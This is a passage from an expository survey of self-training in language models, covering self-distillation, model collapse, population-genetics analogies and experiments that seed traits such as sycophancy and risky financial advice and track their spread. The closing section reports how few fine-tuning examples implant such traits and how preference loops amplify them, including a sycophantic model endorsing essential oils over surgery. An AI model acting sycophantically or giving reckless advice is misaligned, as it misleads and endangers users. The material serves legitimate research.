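Apart from a constant, this is the KL divergence from the model's behaviour with the context to its behaviour without it. At the start of training, the average gradient of the log-probability is

Σ [p₀(y | c, x) − p₀(y | x)] × ∇log p₀(y | x).

The subtracted part is zero, by the zero-gradient identity, but including it shows what causes the model to change. The gradient is zero if the context makes no difference to the replies. Otherwise, training raises the probability of replies that the context makes more likely and lowers the probability of those it makes less likely.

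Suppose a model flatters in 10% of its replies normally, but in 2% when the prompt asks for frank criticism. The developer trains it on the replies it gave with that instruction, but removes the instruction from the prompts. Every reply counts equally and the developer discards none. The average push on the log-odds of flattery is then 0.02 × 0.9 − 0.98 × 0.1 = −0.08, and training can continue until the model flatters 2% of the time without the instruction. If the next round adds the same instruction when generating replies, and it reduces the odds of flattery by the same factor as before, the rate falls to about 0.4%. If the next round leaves it out, the average push is zero and the rate stays at 2% on average.

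The developer sets the direction of change by choosing the instruction before the model writes anything. The method depends on how well the model follows that instruction. An instruction that the model ignores has no effect, whereas a filter could still pick out the few replies that happened to comply.

### Simple self-distillation

The most striking example of useful change without checking answers is simple self-distillation, a method from Zhang and colleagues at Apple. They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, then fine-tuned it on the solutions without testing any of them. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they sampled at a temperature of 1.6, with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8, and trained for 2,500 steps of 32 solutions each. The model's success rate in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming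 problems. All six models they tried improved.

| Model | Temperature when sampling training text | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 69.1% | 74.4% |

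Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@5 rose even more, from 53.5% to 71.6% overall and from 31.1% to 54.1% on the hard problems. Training therefore did more than make the model repeat its most common solution more often, since that would have done little to raise pass@5. On a larger set of 374 earlier problems, the model's pass@1 rose from 45.8% to 54.3%.

Training might only have built better sampling settings into the model, which a user could have applied to the original without any training. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct at many temperatures. Its pass@1 varied only between 41.3% and 43.5%, and the trained model beat the best setting by 11.8 percentage points. The margins for the other Qwen models were 5.8 points (4B-Instruct), 2.2 points (4B-Thinking) and 1.1 points (30B-Thinking). Better temperature settings therefore leave most of the gain unexplained,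 but the larger thinking model gained little beyond what they provide.

Training on programming also changed how some of the smaller models performed on other tasks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on a test of shell commands fell from 47.5% to 31.7%. Llama's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, largely because it often answered with a block of code instead of a number. This habit is a change of disposition that no verifier selected for. The 30B models changed much less.

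### Locks, forks and the three-term loss

Zhang and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a lock, the syntax and the earlier code leave only one sensible next token, though many wrong ones keep a little probability. At a fork, several continuations could each lead to a working solution, such as a loop or a recursive call. Using a single temperature for the whole program requires a compromise, because a low temperature keeps out wrong tokens at the locks but makes the model try the same branch repeatedly, while a high one varies the branches but lets in wrong tokens at the locks.

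Their analysis of the loss shows how training can ease this conflict. At a given position, let S be the set of tokens that survive the sampling settings, and let q be their probabilities after the temperature and truncation. Let K be the total probability that the model in training gives to S, and let p be its distribution within S. The loss at that position is then

−log K + (1 − T) × H(p) + T × D(q‖p_T) + constant,

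where T is the sampling temperature, H is the Rényi entropy of order 1/T (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread), and p_T is p after applying the temperature T.

The term −log K penalises probability outside S, so training moves it onto the tokens that survived. The entropy term adjusts the spread within S. When T is above 1, its coefficient is negative, so a more even spread lowers the loss. When T is below 1, a more concentrated spread lowers it. The KL term keeps the model close to its original preferences among the surviving tokens. It is zero when training begins, because the model is still the one that wrote the text. Without truncation, K is always 1 and its term vanishes. At T = 1, the entropy term vanishes. If both conditions hold, the gradient is zero, which is the zero-gradient identity again.

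Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 99% and ten wrong ones have 0.1% each. A temperature of 1.6 lowers the right token to 88%, but a top-p of 0.8 then keeps only that token, so the training text has it every time. Now suppose three good tokens at a fork have 40%, 34% and 25%, and ten bad ones share the last 1%. The same settings remove the bad tokens and leave the good ones at 38%, 34% and 28%, slightly more even than before.

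After training, a user can raise the temperature with less risk at the locks. Zhang and colleagues show this in a toy problem where every successful path passes through one fork and three locks. The original model's success rate peaked at 8.3%, at a temperature of 0.64. After self-distillation, it peaked at 13.8%, at a temperature of 2.09. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct itself, training concentrated more probability on the highest-ranked tokens, and raising the temperature then left more alternatives available than in the original model.

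The explanation fits these measurements, but the temperature sweep doesn't fully test it. If the trained model matched q exactly at every position, decoding from it would be the same as applying two decoding rules in a row to the original model, first the sampling rule and then the evaluation rule. The original model should then also reach 55.3% without training. The sweep varied the temperature within a single rule, so it can't rule this out. If the original model scored lower with both rules applied, the difference would measure how much the trained model gained by learning something other than q.

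Lee and Liang (2026) report a less favourable result in *Self-Verified Distillation*. They trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered answers to programming questions, and it did worse than the original on both LiveCodeBench v5 and v6. When the model filtered the answers by checking them itself before training, its scores improved by up to 4.2 and 6.7 points respectively. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with a top-p of 0.95. Under the three-term loss, these settings might explain why the two studies' results differ, because a temperature below 1 narrows the forks, while a top-p of 0.95 removes less of the tail than a top-p of 0.8. But the studies also used different models and training recipes, and nobody has varied only the sampling settings.

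Harm is as much evidence for the imitation view as improvement is, because in both cases the model changed without a filter on its answers. But the filtered runs show that selection made a large difference when the sampling settings stayed the same.

### Whether truncation counts as selection

A defender of the selection view can reply that truncation is a filter. Sampling with top-p gives the same result as drawing a token from the untruncated probabilities and redrawing until it falls within the permitted set. This is rejection sampling applied to tokens, with the model's own ranking as the verifier. On this reading, simple self-distillation filters the choice of nearly every token in an answer, though it never filters whole answers.

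The equivalence is exact, but some set of weights can describe any change to the probabilities of outputs that a model can already produce. Temperature multiplies each token's probability p by p^(1/T − 1) before rescaling, and context distillation gives each reply the weight p(y | c, x) / p(y | x). If having such weights is enough to make something selection, then the claim that selection drives change means only that the training text must differ from the model's own distribution, which nobody disputes.

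Truncation differs from a unit test in what its weights depend on. A unit test can favour a correct program that the model rarely writes over a faulty one that it writes often. Truncation can't do this, because it always favours the tokens that the model already ranks highest, so it removes unlikely mistakes and keeps likely ones. It therefore fits better under transmission bias, meaning systematic change that arises while a model produces or learns outputs, than under selection among finished outputs, though this is partly a choice of terminology. Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on whether the gains require truncated training text.

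In one experiment, researchers sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at a temperature of 2.0 without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, and many that began sensibly turned into a mixture of languages partway through. After training on this text, the model's pass@1 rose from 42.4% to 48.1% and its pass@5 from 53.5% to 64.0%. Filtering of the training tokens can't explain the gain, because the researchers didn't filter them, and correct solutions can't explain much of it either.

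The 48.1% is the best result from 100 combinations of checkpoint and evaluation temperature. Choosing the best by its test score is itself a kind of selection, applied to models instead of answers, and it makes the number somewhat too high. But 62 of the 100 combinations beat the original model, so a lucky choice among them does not fully explain the improvement.

All 100 evaluations also used truncation, with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this truncation had to remove the unlikely tokens that training had left in place. Scores fell below the original model's once the evaluation temperature reached 1.3. Results were better when truncation was also used to generate the training text, as in the main experiment, where the score was 55.3%.

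According to the paper's own theory, if sampling is not truncated, a model that learned its target perfectly would be identical to the original at another temperature. The trained model did best at an evaluation temperature of 0.9, so it should match the original at 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8 with the same truncation. But the sweep of the original model, which used a top-p of 0.8, never got above 43.5%. Either the original does much better with settings outside that sweep, or training on the near-gibberish did something other than reproduce its distribution.

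GPT-OSS-20B was also trained on untruncated text, and it gained 5.3 points. But Zhang and colleagues evaluated the original model without truncation and the trained model with it, so the gain combines the effects of training and of the different evaluation settings. The experiments therefore show that a model can improve without a token filter on its training text, but not that it can improve without truncation at any stage.

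### Separating the sampler from the learner

If a model changes after unfiltered training, we can't tell from the final scores alone whether the sampler or the learner caused the change. Han (2026), in *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models*, separates the two causes in a different kind of language model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills in several at a time. The model chooses the tokens in each step independently, so if two words always occur together in its distribution, filling in both at once can produce a mismatched pair. Its usual sampler therefore doesn't reproduce the model's own distribution, and training on those samples would change the model even if learning were perfect.

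Han's method adds a second set of samples to each round. Call the training texts D₀ and the trained model's ordinary samples D₁. Han also has the trained model fill in one token at a time, which avoids the independence problem, and calls these samples Q₁. For any measured quantity,

D₁ − D₀ = (Q₁ − D₀) + (D₁ − Q₁).

The difference Q₁ − D₀ is learning error, because a model that learned perfectly would reproduce its training texts when filling in one token at a time. The difference D₁ − Q₁ comes from the sampler.

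Han applied this to two pretrained models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, which trained on their own answers to 2,000 school mathematics questions per round. The sampler filled in four randomly chosen positions at a time, and Han measured the position of the first end-of-answer token. Over four rounds, the average position fell from about 199 to 47 in LLaDA and from about 170 to 53 in Dream, although the models kept writing text after that token. Learning error and the sampler contributed about equally. In LLaDA's first round, learning error moved the token 51.6 positions earlier and the sampler moved it another 48.3. For Dream, the figures were 24.4 and 26.1.

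A theorem in the same paper supports this division. It covers a sampler that fills in four tokens per step and limits how far one round can lower the chance of reaching a given point without an end token. Under certain conditions, that chance can fall no lower than its fourth power, for example from 90% to 66%. The drop over LLaDA's full round exceeded this limit, but the sampler's part of the drop did not, and learning error accounts for the excess. Four more training runs of the same round also produced models whose texts ended earlier than the training texts, so the error had a consistent direction. Han rules out some explanations but does not identify the cause.

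When Han trained LLaDA only on its own answers that scored as correct, pass@1 rose from 13.5% to 21.7%, but the first end token still moved to position 48. The filter checked for the right number anywhere in the text, including after the end token, so it did not test whether an answer ended in the proper place. When half of each training set consisted of answers that the original model had written one token at a time, the first end token still moved, to about position 61.

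The sampler's contribution doesn't carry over directly to ordinary language models, which write one token at a time. At a temperature of 1 without truncation, their samples follow their own distribution exactly, so any systematic change must come from learning. Han's result doesn't establish how large that learning error would be in ordinary models, because LLaDA and Dream learned from text their sampler had already distorted.

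Han also shows that a standard control experiment can be misleading. In a set of small models, the parallel sampler alone would have raised the frequency of a rare event by 3.6 percentage points over three rounds. But the difference between the parallel runs and control runs that wrote one token at a time was only 1.1 points. Subtracting the control hid most of the sampler's effect because learning errors raised the frequency by 1.7 points in the control runs and lowered it by 0.6 points in the parallel runs.

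## Drift and selection in population genetics, applied to self-training

A gene variant can become more common in a population because it helps its carriers reproduce, because of luck, or because genes change as they pass from parents to offspring. Population geneticists treat the total change as the sum of these effects and estimate each one. According to the third view of self-generated training, researchers can measure selection and imitation in the same way. Some of the formulas carry over directly, but others rest on assumptions that don't hold for language models.

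### Chance in a finite sample

The Wright-Fisher model, the standard model of chance in genetics, describes a population of fixed size N in which each generation completely replaces the last. Every new member copies the gene of a random parent. If a share p of the parents carry a variant, the number of carriers among their offspring follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The expected share is still p, but the actual share varies around it with a standard deviation of

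√(p(1 − p) / N).

In a training loop, a behaviour corresponds to a variant, the sampled outputs to a population, and a round to a generation. If a model flatters in 10% of its replies and learns each set of 1,000 samples perfectly, drift changes its rate of flattery by about 0.95 percentage points per round, with no bias towards more or less flattery. Each round starts from the rate that the last one produced, so the deviations accumulate. Their standard deviation is 3.0 points after ten rounds and 9.3 points after a hundred.

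A rare behaviour can disappear. If the model shows it once in 1,000 replies, the chance that 1,000 samples contain no example of it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. A model that learned perfectly from those samples would never show the behaviour, so no later sample could bring it back.

Drift can also make common behaviours disappear or take over completely, but this takes much longer. Without selection, the chance that a behaviour eventually takes over equals its starting share. Flattery that starts at 10% would take over in one run out of ten and vanish in the other nine, after about 650 rounds on average. Experiments with language models usually stop after ten rounds or fewer, so drift matters mainly for rare behaviours and small samples.

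### When selection outweighs drift

Geneticists write s for the relative advantage of a variant. In a training loop, s is 0.01 if a filter passes outputs with the behaviour 1% more often than outputs without it, for example 50.5% against 50%. The earlier filter, which passes 60% of flattering replies and 40% of plain ones, has an s of 0.5.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived an approximate formula for the chance that a variant with starting share p eventually takes over:

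(1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

With 1,000 outputs per round, an advantage of 0.01 and a starting share of 1%, the behaviour has about an 18% chance of taking over, compared with 1% under pure drift. It disappears in the other 82% or so of runs, usually while it is still rare.

The formula is accurate enough for this purpose. For a single carrier in a population of 1,000 with an advantage of 0.1, it gives 18.1%, and *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* reports an exact value of 17.6%.

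The next table applies it to flattery that starts at 10%. N is the number of outputs that enter training after the filter.

| N | Takeover if the filter favours flattery by 1% | Takeover if the filter has no preference | Takeover if the filter disfavours flattery by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 21.0% | 10% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 10% | practically zero |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | practically zero |

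Selection prevails over drift when the product Ns is well above 1. When Ns is well below 1, the result is close to pure drift, and a behaviour that the filter disfavours takes over almost as often as one it favours.

Takeovers can take hundreds of rounds, so for short experiments it is more useful to compare how fast selection and drift change the rate of flattering replies. The filter that passes 51% of flattering replies and 49% of plain ones raises that rate by about 0.36 percentage points in the first round, less than the 0.95 points of drift with 1,000 training outputs. But selection's effect grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while drift grows with the square root of that number, so selection catches up after about seven rounds. With 10,000 training outputs, selection exceeds drift after one round. The 60/40 filter adds 4.3 points in its first round, which exceeds drift even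 with a few hundred outputs.

### The Price equation

The imitation view doesn't depend on drift, though. It mostly concerns changes with a consistent direction, such as those from a low sampling temperature, and the basic Wright-Fisher model leaves them out. An equation by George Price, who worked on evolutionary theory in London, includes them:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz).

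Here z is a parent's trait, w is the parent's relative contribution to the next generation, scaled to average 1, and Δz is the offspring's trait minus the parent's. The first term is selection, and the second is transmission, or transmission bias if Δz is systematic. The equation follows from these definitions. The new average is the average of w × (z + Δz), and because w averages 1, subtracting the old average of z from the average of w × z leaves the covariance. Gardner (2020) emphasises in *Price's equation made clear* that the equation requires no assumptions about genes, or even about biology.

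For flattery, let z be 1 if a reply flatters and 0 if it doesn't. Under the 60/40 filter, w is 1.43 for flattering replies and 0.95 for plain ones, so the covariance is 0.043, which matches the rise from 10% to 14.3% given by the reweighting formula. If the trained model then flatters in 12% of its replies, the transmission term is −2.3 points, which is the new model's rate minus the flattering share of the training set. This calculation works even though nobody can trace a new reply back to one particular old reply.

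If w counts how often each possible output actually enters the training set, a chance excess of flattering samples counts as selection. Gardner separates chance from selection by defining w as the expected contribution, averaged over everything that could have happened. In a training loop, an experimenter can get much the same result by measuring the rate of flattering samples at every stage, as in this invented example.

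| Stage | Rate of flattery | Change | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10.0% | | |
| 1,000 sampled replies | 11.0% | +1.0 points | Chance or sampling settings |
| Replies that pass the filter | 15.6% | +4.6 points | Selection |
| New model | 13.6% | −2.0 points | Learning |

Repeating the round many times with new random samples separates systematic change from chance. The average of each change across the repeats is systematic, and the scatter around that average is due to chance.

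Critics have compared the Price equation to a footballer's answer that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents, which is true but uninformative. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly this answer, and that the equation defines selection without predicting how much of it will occur. For training loops the criticism is partly right, since the equation doesn't predict which term will be larger or explain why learning shifted the rate. But it does prevent people from missing changes that cancel out. If a filter multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5 and imperfect learning then multiplies them by two-thirds, the rate stays at 10%, and someone who only compared the two models would wrongly conclude that nothing had happened.

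### A theory of recycled text

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) is the fullest attempt to apply population genetics to language models. Its theory covers text that models write, publish and then learn from. The theory uses n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting what followed the previous n − 1 words in a corpus. In each generation, new model-written text replaces a share α of the corpus.

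For single words drawn independently, full replacement is exactly the Wright-Fisher model. Riis proves that a word filling k of the M positions in the corpus eventually disappears with probability 1 − k/M, whatever the value of α. Keeping some of the old text only slows the process. If new text replaces a random quarter of the corpus each generation, the variance per generation is 44% of what it is under full replacement. A word that occurs once then has a 19% chance of disappearing in the next generation, compared with 37% under full replacement.

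Riis also ran the loop on the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle and on texts by Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using models that predict each word from the previous two. After twelve generations of full replacement, between 41% and 47% of the distinct words survived, but only about 17% to 21% of the distinct three-word sequences did. A sequence survives only if all three of its words survive and come up again in the right order. When a model has no examples left of a pair of words, it predicts from a shorter context, and its prose becomes more generic. The same process can be useful because it also removes rare misspellings.

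A second theorem compares two ways that people or programs publish text. In descriptive publication, they publish what they generate without holding it to any standard of quality. Riis proves that the only stable corpora are then those that a short-context model could have generated by itself, so a model gains nothing by reading further back. In normative publication, they score or check the text first, as when a mathematician publishes only valid proofs. A stable corpus can then keep patterns longer than the short context if the standard requires them. The proof covers rules that shift weight gradually between better and worse texts, but not every filter with a hard cut-off.

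Riis illustrated this with an artificial language of five symbols and models that work with blocks of three symbols. Riis measured the KL divergence between the five-symbol blocks in the corpus and those that a three-symbol model would generate. After 40 generations, the divergence was below 0.00001 bits under descriptive publication and 2.57 bits under normative publication, out of a theoretical maximum of 4.64 bits.

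The size of this contrast is weak evidence about the effect of selection. In the normative run, 80% of each generation came from a fixed distribution that Riis had specified in advance. A filter can only reweight what the models write, but this run kept adding text from outside. Geneticists would call that migration, and it guarantees that the longer patterns persist. The descriptive run began with text from a three-symbol model, so by the paper's own definition the longer patterns should have been almost absent from the start.

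The second theorem isn't about drift either, because it assumes an unlimited corpus with no sampling noise. Longer patterns disappear under descriptive publication because a short-context model can't represent them, which is transmission bias in the terms of the Price equation.

Riis doesn't claim that transformers, the networks behind current language models, behave like n-gram models. One difference directly affects the drift theorem. Riis's models give unseen words a probability of exactly zero, whereas a transformer's softmax function gives every token a probability above zero. A missing word or behaviour can therefore come back in a transformer, unless truncation keeps removing it.

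### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline of a model that trains on model-made data for many rounds. A 2024 *Nature* article by Shumailov and colleagues made the idea widely known. It described how rare content disappears when each model learns only from the previous model's output. Drift explains part of this, but fitting error, the gap between a training set and what the model learns from it, can add other changes, which may be consistently in one direction.

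Drift alone is slow. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculate how long a word survives when each model learns the word frequencies in its sample perfectly. The time a word takes to disappear is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus. By their formula, the chance of surviving ten rounds is about 16% for a word that occurred once and 82% for one that occurred ten times, while a word that occurred a hundred times is almost certain to survive. They similarly find that the spread of a bell-shaped distribution shrinks to nothing over roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round. If models learn well, large training sets should therefore protect everything except the rarest content.

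Real models can change much faster than that. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) had eight small open models write text for a shared pool of 2,100 passages, then retrained all eight from their original parameters on the whole pool. When each model supplied an equal share, common function words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per 1,000 words over five generations. The models' sentences lost articles and pronouns and often ended in chains of loosely related words, though the models didn't start repeating themselves.

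Chance can't account for this decline. Even if each passage had only 50 words, independent sampling would change the rate of function words by little more than 1 per 1,000 in a generation, but the actual fall averaged 27 per 1,000. All eight models moved in nearly the same direction, and so did a second run with different random samples. The cosine between the two runs' directions of change was 0.993, where 1 would mean they were identical. Liu and Han call the change drift, but in the genetic sense it is mostly transmission bias. The comparison does not establish whether the bias arose when the models wrote the passages or when they learned from them.

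Other researchers have since shown that collapse is not inevitable. According to Liu and Han's account of this work, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) avoided collapse by adding each round's text to the earlier data instead of replacing it. Bertrand and colleagues (2024) found that a loop remains stable if enough of the data is real. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers use "model collapse" to mean several different things.

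The Wright-Fisher model shows why accumulating data helps. In the flattery example, suppose the developer keeps the first 1,000 replies and adds 1,000 new ones each round. Each round's new replies make up a smaller share of the total than the last round's did, so their sampling error changes the rate less. The standard deviation of the rate never exceeds about 0.8 points, however long the loop runs. If each round's replies replaced the previous ones instead, it would reach 9.3 points after a hundred rounds.

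Accumulating data stops drift but only slows a consistent transmission bias. If every new batch contains one percentage point more flattery than the data its model was trained on, the rate of flattery rises by ten points in ten rounds when each batch replaces the old data, and by two points when the batches accumulate. With accumulation, the rate keeps rising after that, but ever more slowly. Fresh human text had a similar effect in Liu and Han's experiment, where models trained on a pool that was a quarter or half human text went through the same changes more slowly.

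### Loss of variety from noise alone

Drift can make a model's outputs less varied long before any behaviour disappears. The usual measure of variety is entropy, −Σ p log p, which is highest when all outputs are equally likely and zero when one output is certain. A model that flatters 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.325 for the choice between flattering and not flattering, using natural logarithms. Suppose sampling noise moves the rate to 8% or 12% with equal probability. The average rate is still 10%, but the average entropy is 0.323, because entropy falls more at 8% than it rises at 12%.

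Huang and colleagues prove a related theorem for plain imitation by small gradient steps, where the noise averages zero in the parameters rather than in the probabilities. If entropy is concave along every possible update, meaning that its graph bends downwards, expected entropy can't rise. If the concavity is strict, noise lowers expected entropy by at least an amount proportional to the squared step size divided by the batch size.

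The concavity condition doesn't always hold. If a single parameter, the log-odds of flattery, controls the model, entropy is concave only when the rate of flattery is between about 18% and 82%. At 10%, noise in this parameter slightly raises the expected entropy. Huang and colleagues assume the condition without checking it in a language model, so the theorem shows that noise can reduce variety but doesn't prove that it does so in every loop.

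In their most surprising experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on its own answers to school mathematics questions and gave every answer a reward of −1. The average update is still zero, as it is for any constant reward, so the theorem again predicts a fall in the expected entropy wherever its condition holds. One might instead expect variety to increase, because common outputs receive the penalty most often.

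In the flattery example, nine steps out of ten penalise a plain reply and move the model slightly towards flattery, which increases variety. The tenth penalises a flattering reply and moves the model back nine times as far. Entropy should therefore rise often and occasionally drop sharply. Huang and colleagues report rare, large drops and a long-run downward trend. But the theorem is about the average over many runs, and they used only one random seed. A single run with a few large drops can't establish that average.

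A comparison in reinforcement learning gives more direct evidence that noise matters. Researchers often subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of several samples, from each output's reward, which makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected direction. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell less with such techniques than without them, although the models reached similar rewards on the training set. Some of these techniques also rescale the rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate noise perfectly.

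### Where the analogy breaks down

An organism carries its own genes, but all of a model's outputs come from the same parameters. In the Wright-Fisher model, a variant with no carriers is lost, whereas a language model trained on no examples of a behaviour may only become slightly less likely to show it. Examples of related behaviours may even make it more likely. Selection for one trait can also change others, much as one gene can affect several features of an animal.

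Shared parameters also mean that the population size N in the formulas can differ greatly from the number of outputs. N is an effective population size, the size of an ideal Wright-Fisher population that would drift equally fast. If 1,000 replies answer only 50 prompts, and the model nearly always treats the same prompt the same way, the sample contains little more information than 50 independent replies would.

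Small gradient steps reduce drift. Suppose the flattering model trains on 1,000 of its replies in batches of 32, always sampled from the latest version, with a step size of 0.1 in the log-odds. The standard deviation of its flattery rate is then about 0.27 percentage points, compared with 0.95 if it learned the whole sample perfectly, so it drifts like a Wright-Fisher population of roughly 13,000.

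Smaller steps weaken selection too, but less than they weaken drift. Halving the step size halves the effect of selection per step and cuts the variance from noise to a quarter. The effective Ns therefore doubles, though the model needs twice as many steps to move equally far. A developer can use smaller steps to strengthen selection relative to drift without changing the filter.

Many traits also don't come in separate variants. A reply can flatter a little or a lot, and an image can be more or less blurred. Geneticists treat height in a similar way, with a rule called the breeder's equation:

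change in the population's average = h² × (average of the selected parents − average of all parents).

The factor h² is heritability, the share of the variation that parents pass on. In a language model, it measures how much of the difference between the filtered replies and the model's average reply the next model learns. If a model's replies average 30 on a 100-point scale of flattery, the replies that pass a filter average 40, and the next model, trained on those replies, averages 35, then h² is 0.5.

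Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, apply this approach to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that they repeatedly trained on its own pictures. The guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt shapes a picture, mattered most. High values led to excessive detail and saturated colours over six rounds, while low values made the pictures increasingly blurred. Yoon and colleagues reproduced the change in the amount of fine detail by modelling a high guidance scale as selection of the 5% of pictures with the most detail, and a low one as selection of the 30% with the least.

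But the guidance scale acts while the model produces a picture, and nobody selected any pictures afterwards. This makes it a source of transmission bias, like temperature. A curve of averages over time therefore can't show what caused a change, even if a selection model fits the curve well.

### Selection or reconstruction

Researchers in cultural evolution, who study how stories, skills and customs spread, have a similar dispute. Dan Sperber and Nicolas Claidière argue that people usually reconstruct what they hear rather than copy it, and that because human minds work alike, people tend to change it in the same direction. A folk tale can lose its odd details and settle into a familiar form even if no one prefers that version. Alex Mesoudi and Alberto Acerbi reply that an evolutionary theory can include both reconstruction and selection, and that their relative importance has to be measured.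 *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems*, which applies the Price equation to shared knowledge, also allows for both processes at once.

Mesoudi and Acerbi's position fits language models better than a general verdict for either side, because how faithfully traits are passed on depends on the training set-up. A loop with exact sampling and careful training may keep the rate of flattery almost unchanged, whereas the rate of function words in Liu and Han's models changed within a single generation. Sperber and Claidière's point still matters for selection, because a filter's effects can accumulate only to the extent that training preserves them.

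An experimenter could test how well a self-training loop preserves a trait such as flattery by filtering for flattering replies until they make up 40% of the model's output, then continuing for several rounds without the filter. If transmission is faithful, repeated runs will scatter around 40%. If reconstruction is strong, the runs will move towards some other rate, and runs that start at 5% will move up towards the same rate.

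## What happens to a model's traits when nothing is filtered

Roe and colleagues ran an experiment much like this one. They trained models to show a trait, let them and their successors train on their own unfiltered text, and scored the trait after every round. The trait usually faded or held steady. It grew reliably only when training also used examples of replies to avoid.

### Seven seeded traits

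The seven traits were sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA, and misalignment, which here meant giving recklessly risky financial advice. To seed a trait, Roe and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on a few model-written examples of it. They looked for the smallest number of examples that would raise the trait score above each of 5%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so that runs would start from different levels. For sycophancy, 14 examples were enough to pass 20%, and 18 to pass 80%.

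Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored replies to 12 test prompts per trait on a scale of 1 to 100. A trait counted as growing if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seeded model's score.

In the supervised arm of the experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on all the answers. In the document arm, four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters continued neutral opening lines, such as a headline about a science competition, into free-form documents. These documents were a small-scale stand-in for model-written text on the web.

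The outcome depended heavily on how much text each round used. With 250 or 1,000 replies per round, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, in some runs for 20 rounds. With a few dozen replies, the results were erratic. Qwen3-4B became luckier when its seed set had 24 examples and each round had 30 or 40 replies, but with 26 seed examples the score fell to near zero by the sixth round. In the document arm, the trait grew in 12 of 270 runs (about 4%).

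Most of this fits the earlier calculations. The original model acts as a prior and pulls the trait back, and more text per round weakens the pull. Small samples also cause a lot of drift. If a model shows a trait in half of its replies and learns each set of 30 replies perfectly, chance alone moves the rate by about 9 percentage points per round and 18 points over four rounds. Some runs would pass the 15-point threshold by chance.

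But luck doesn't seem to explain all of the growth. Roe and colleagues took supervised runs in which a trait had grown and repeated them with new random seeds. When they kept the same seeded model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats. Hopelessness was the trait in 60 of those repeats, and it grew again in 36 of them. Noise should lower a score about as often as it raises it, so this many large rises suggest that something was consistently raising the score, even though nobody favoured the hopeless replies.

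When they retrained the seeded model as well, the trait grew in only 1 of 170 repeats. Many of the retrained models probably never acquired the trait, so this is weaker evidence that growth is fragile than it appears. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples took the seeded model from the 5% level to the 40% level, so a different random seed could easily produce one with no trait to amplify.

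As a trait grew, the model usually became less coherent. Models with the strongest luck trait wrote little but rows of lucky emojis, and those with the strongest hopelessness trait repeated the same apology or token. The judge gave such text a high trait score even though it was barely a reply. Roe and colleagues see this incoherence as a natural deterrent, because nobody would deploy a model in that state. Models that grew more sycophantic were an exception, since they stayed fluent while praising plans such as replacing surgery with essential oils.

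### Pairs of replies to prefer and avoid

The third arm used direct preference optimisation on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, its loss is

−log σ( β × [ log p(y⁺)/p_ref(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p_ref(y⁻) ] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The reference model p_ref is the model as it stood at the start of the round, and a larger β keeps training closer to it.

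Roe and colleagues seeded the trait with 100 pairs of replies, in which the preferred reply showed the trait and the rejected one came from the original model. Each later round used 40 to 160 pairs, with preferred replies from the latest model and rejected ones from the original model. This setup simulates users who always prefer the newest version.

Nobody read the replies before training, so the labels depend only on which model wrote each reply, with the latest model's preferred and the original's rejected. The latest model shows the trait more often, so the preferred replies contain more of it. In the Price equation, this is a positive covariance between weight and trait, which the other two arms lack, and it has the same effect as selecting for the trait.

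The lucky trait grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per round. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment barely. Coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. The growth depended on continuing to train the latest model, as the table shows.

| Training | Each round restarts from the original model | Each round continues from the latest model |
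|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all outputs | Traits mostly fade or hold; growth in 12 of 270 document runs | No growth in the document runs; hopelessness sometimes grew, much as with restarts |
| Preference pairs | Almost no growth | Growth across a wide range of settings |

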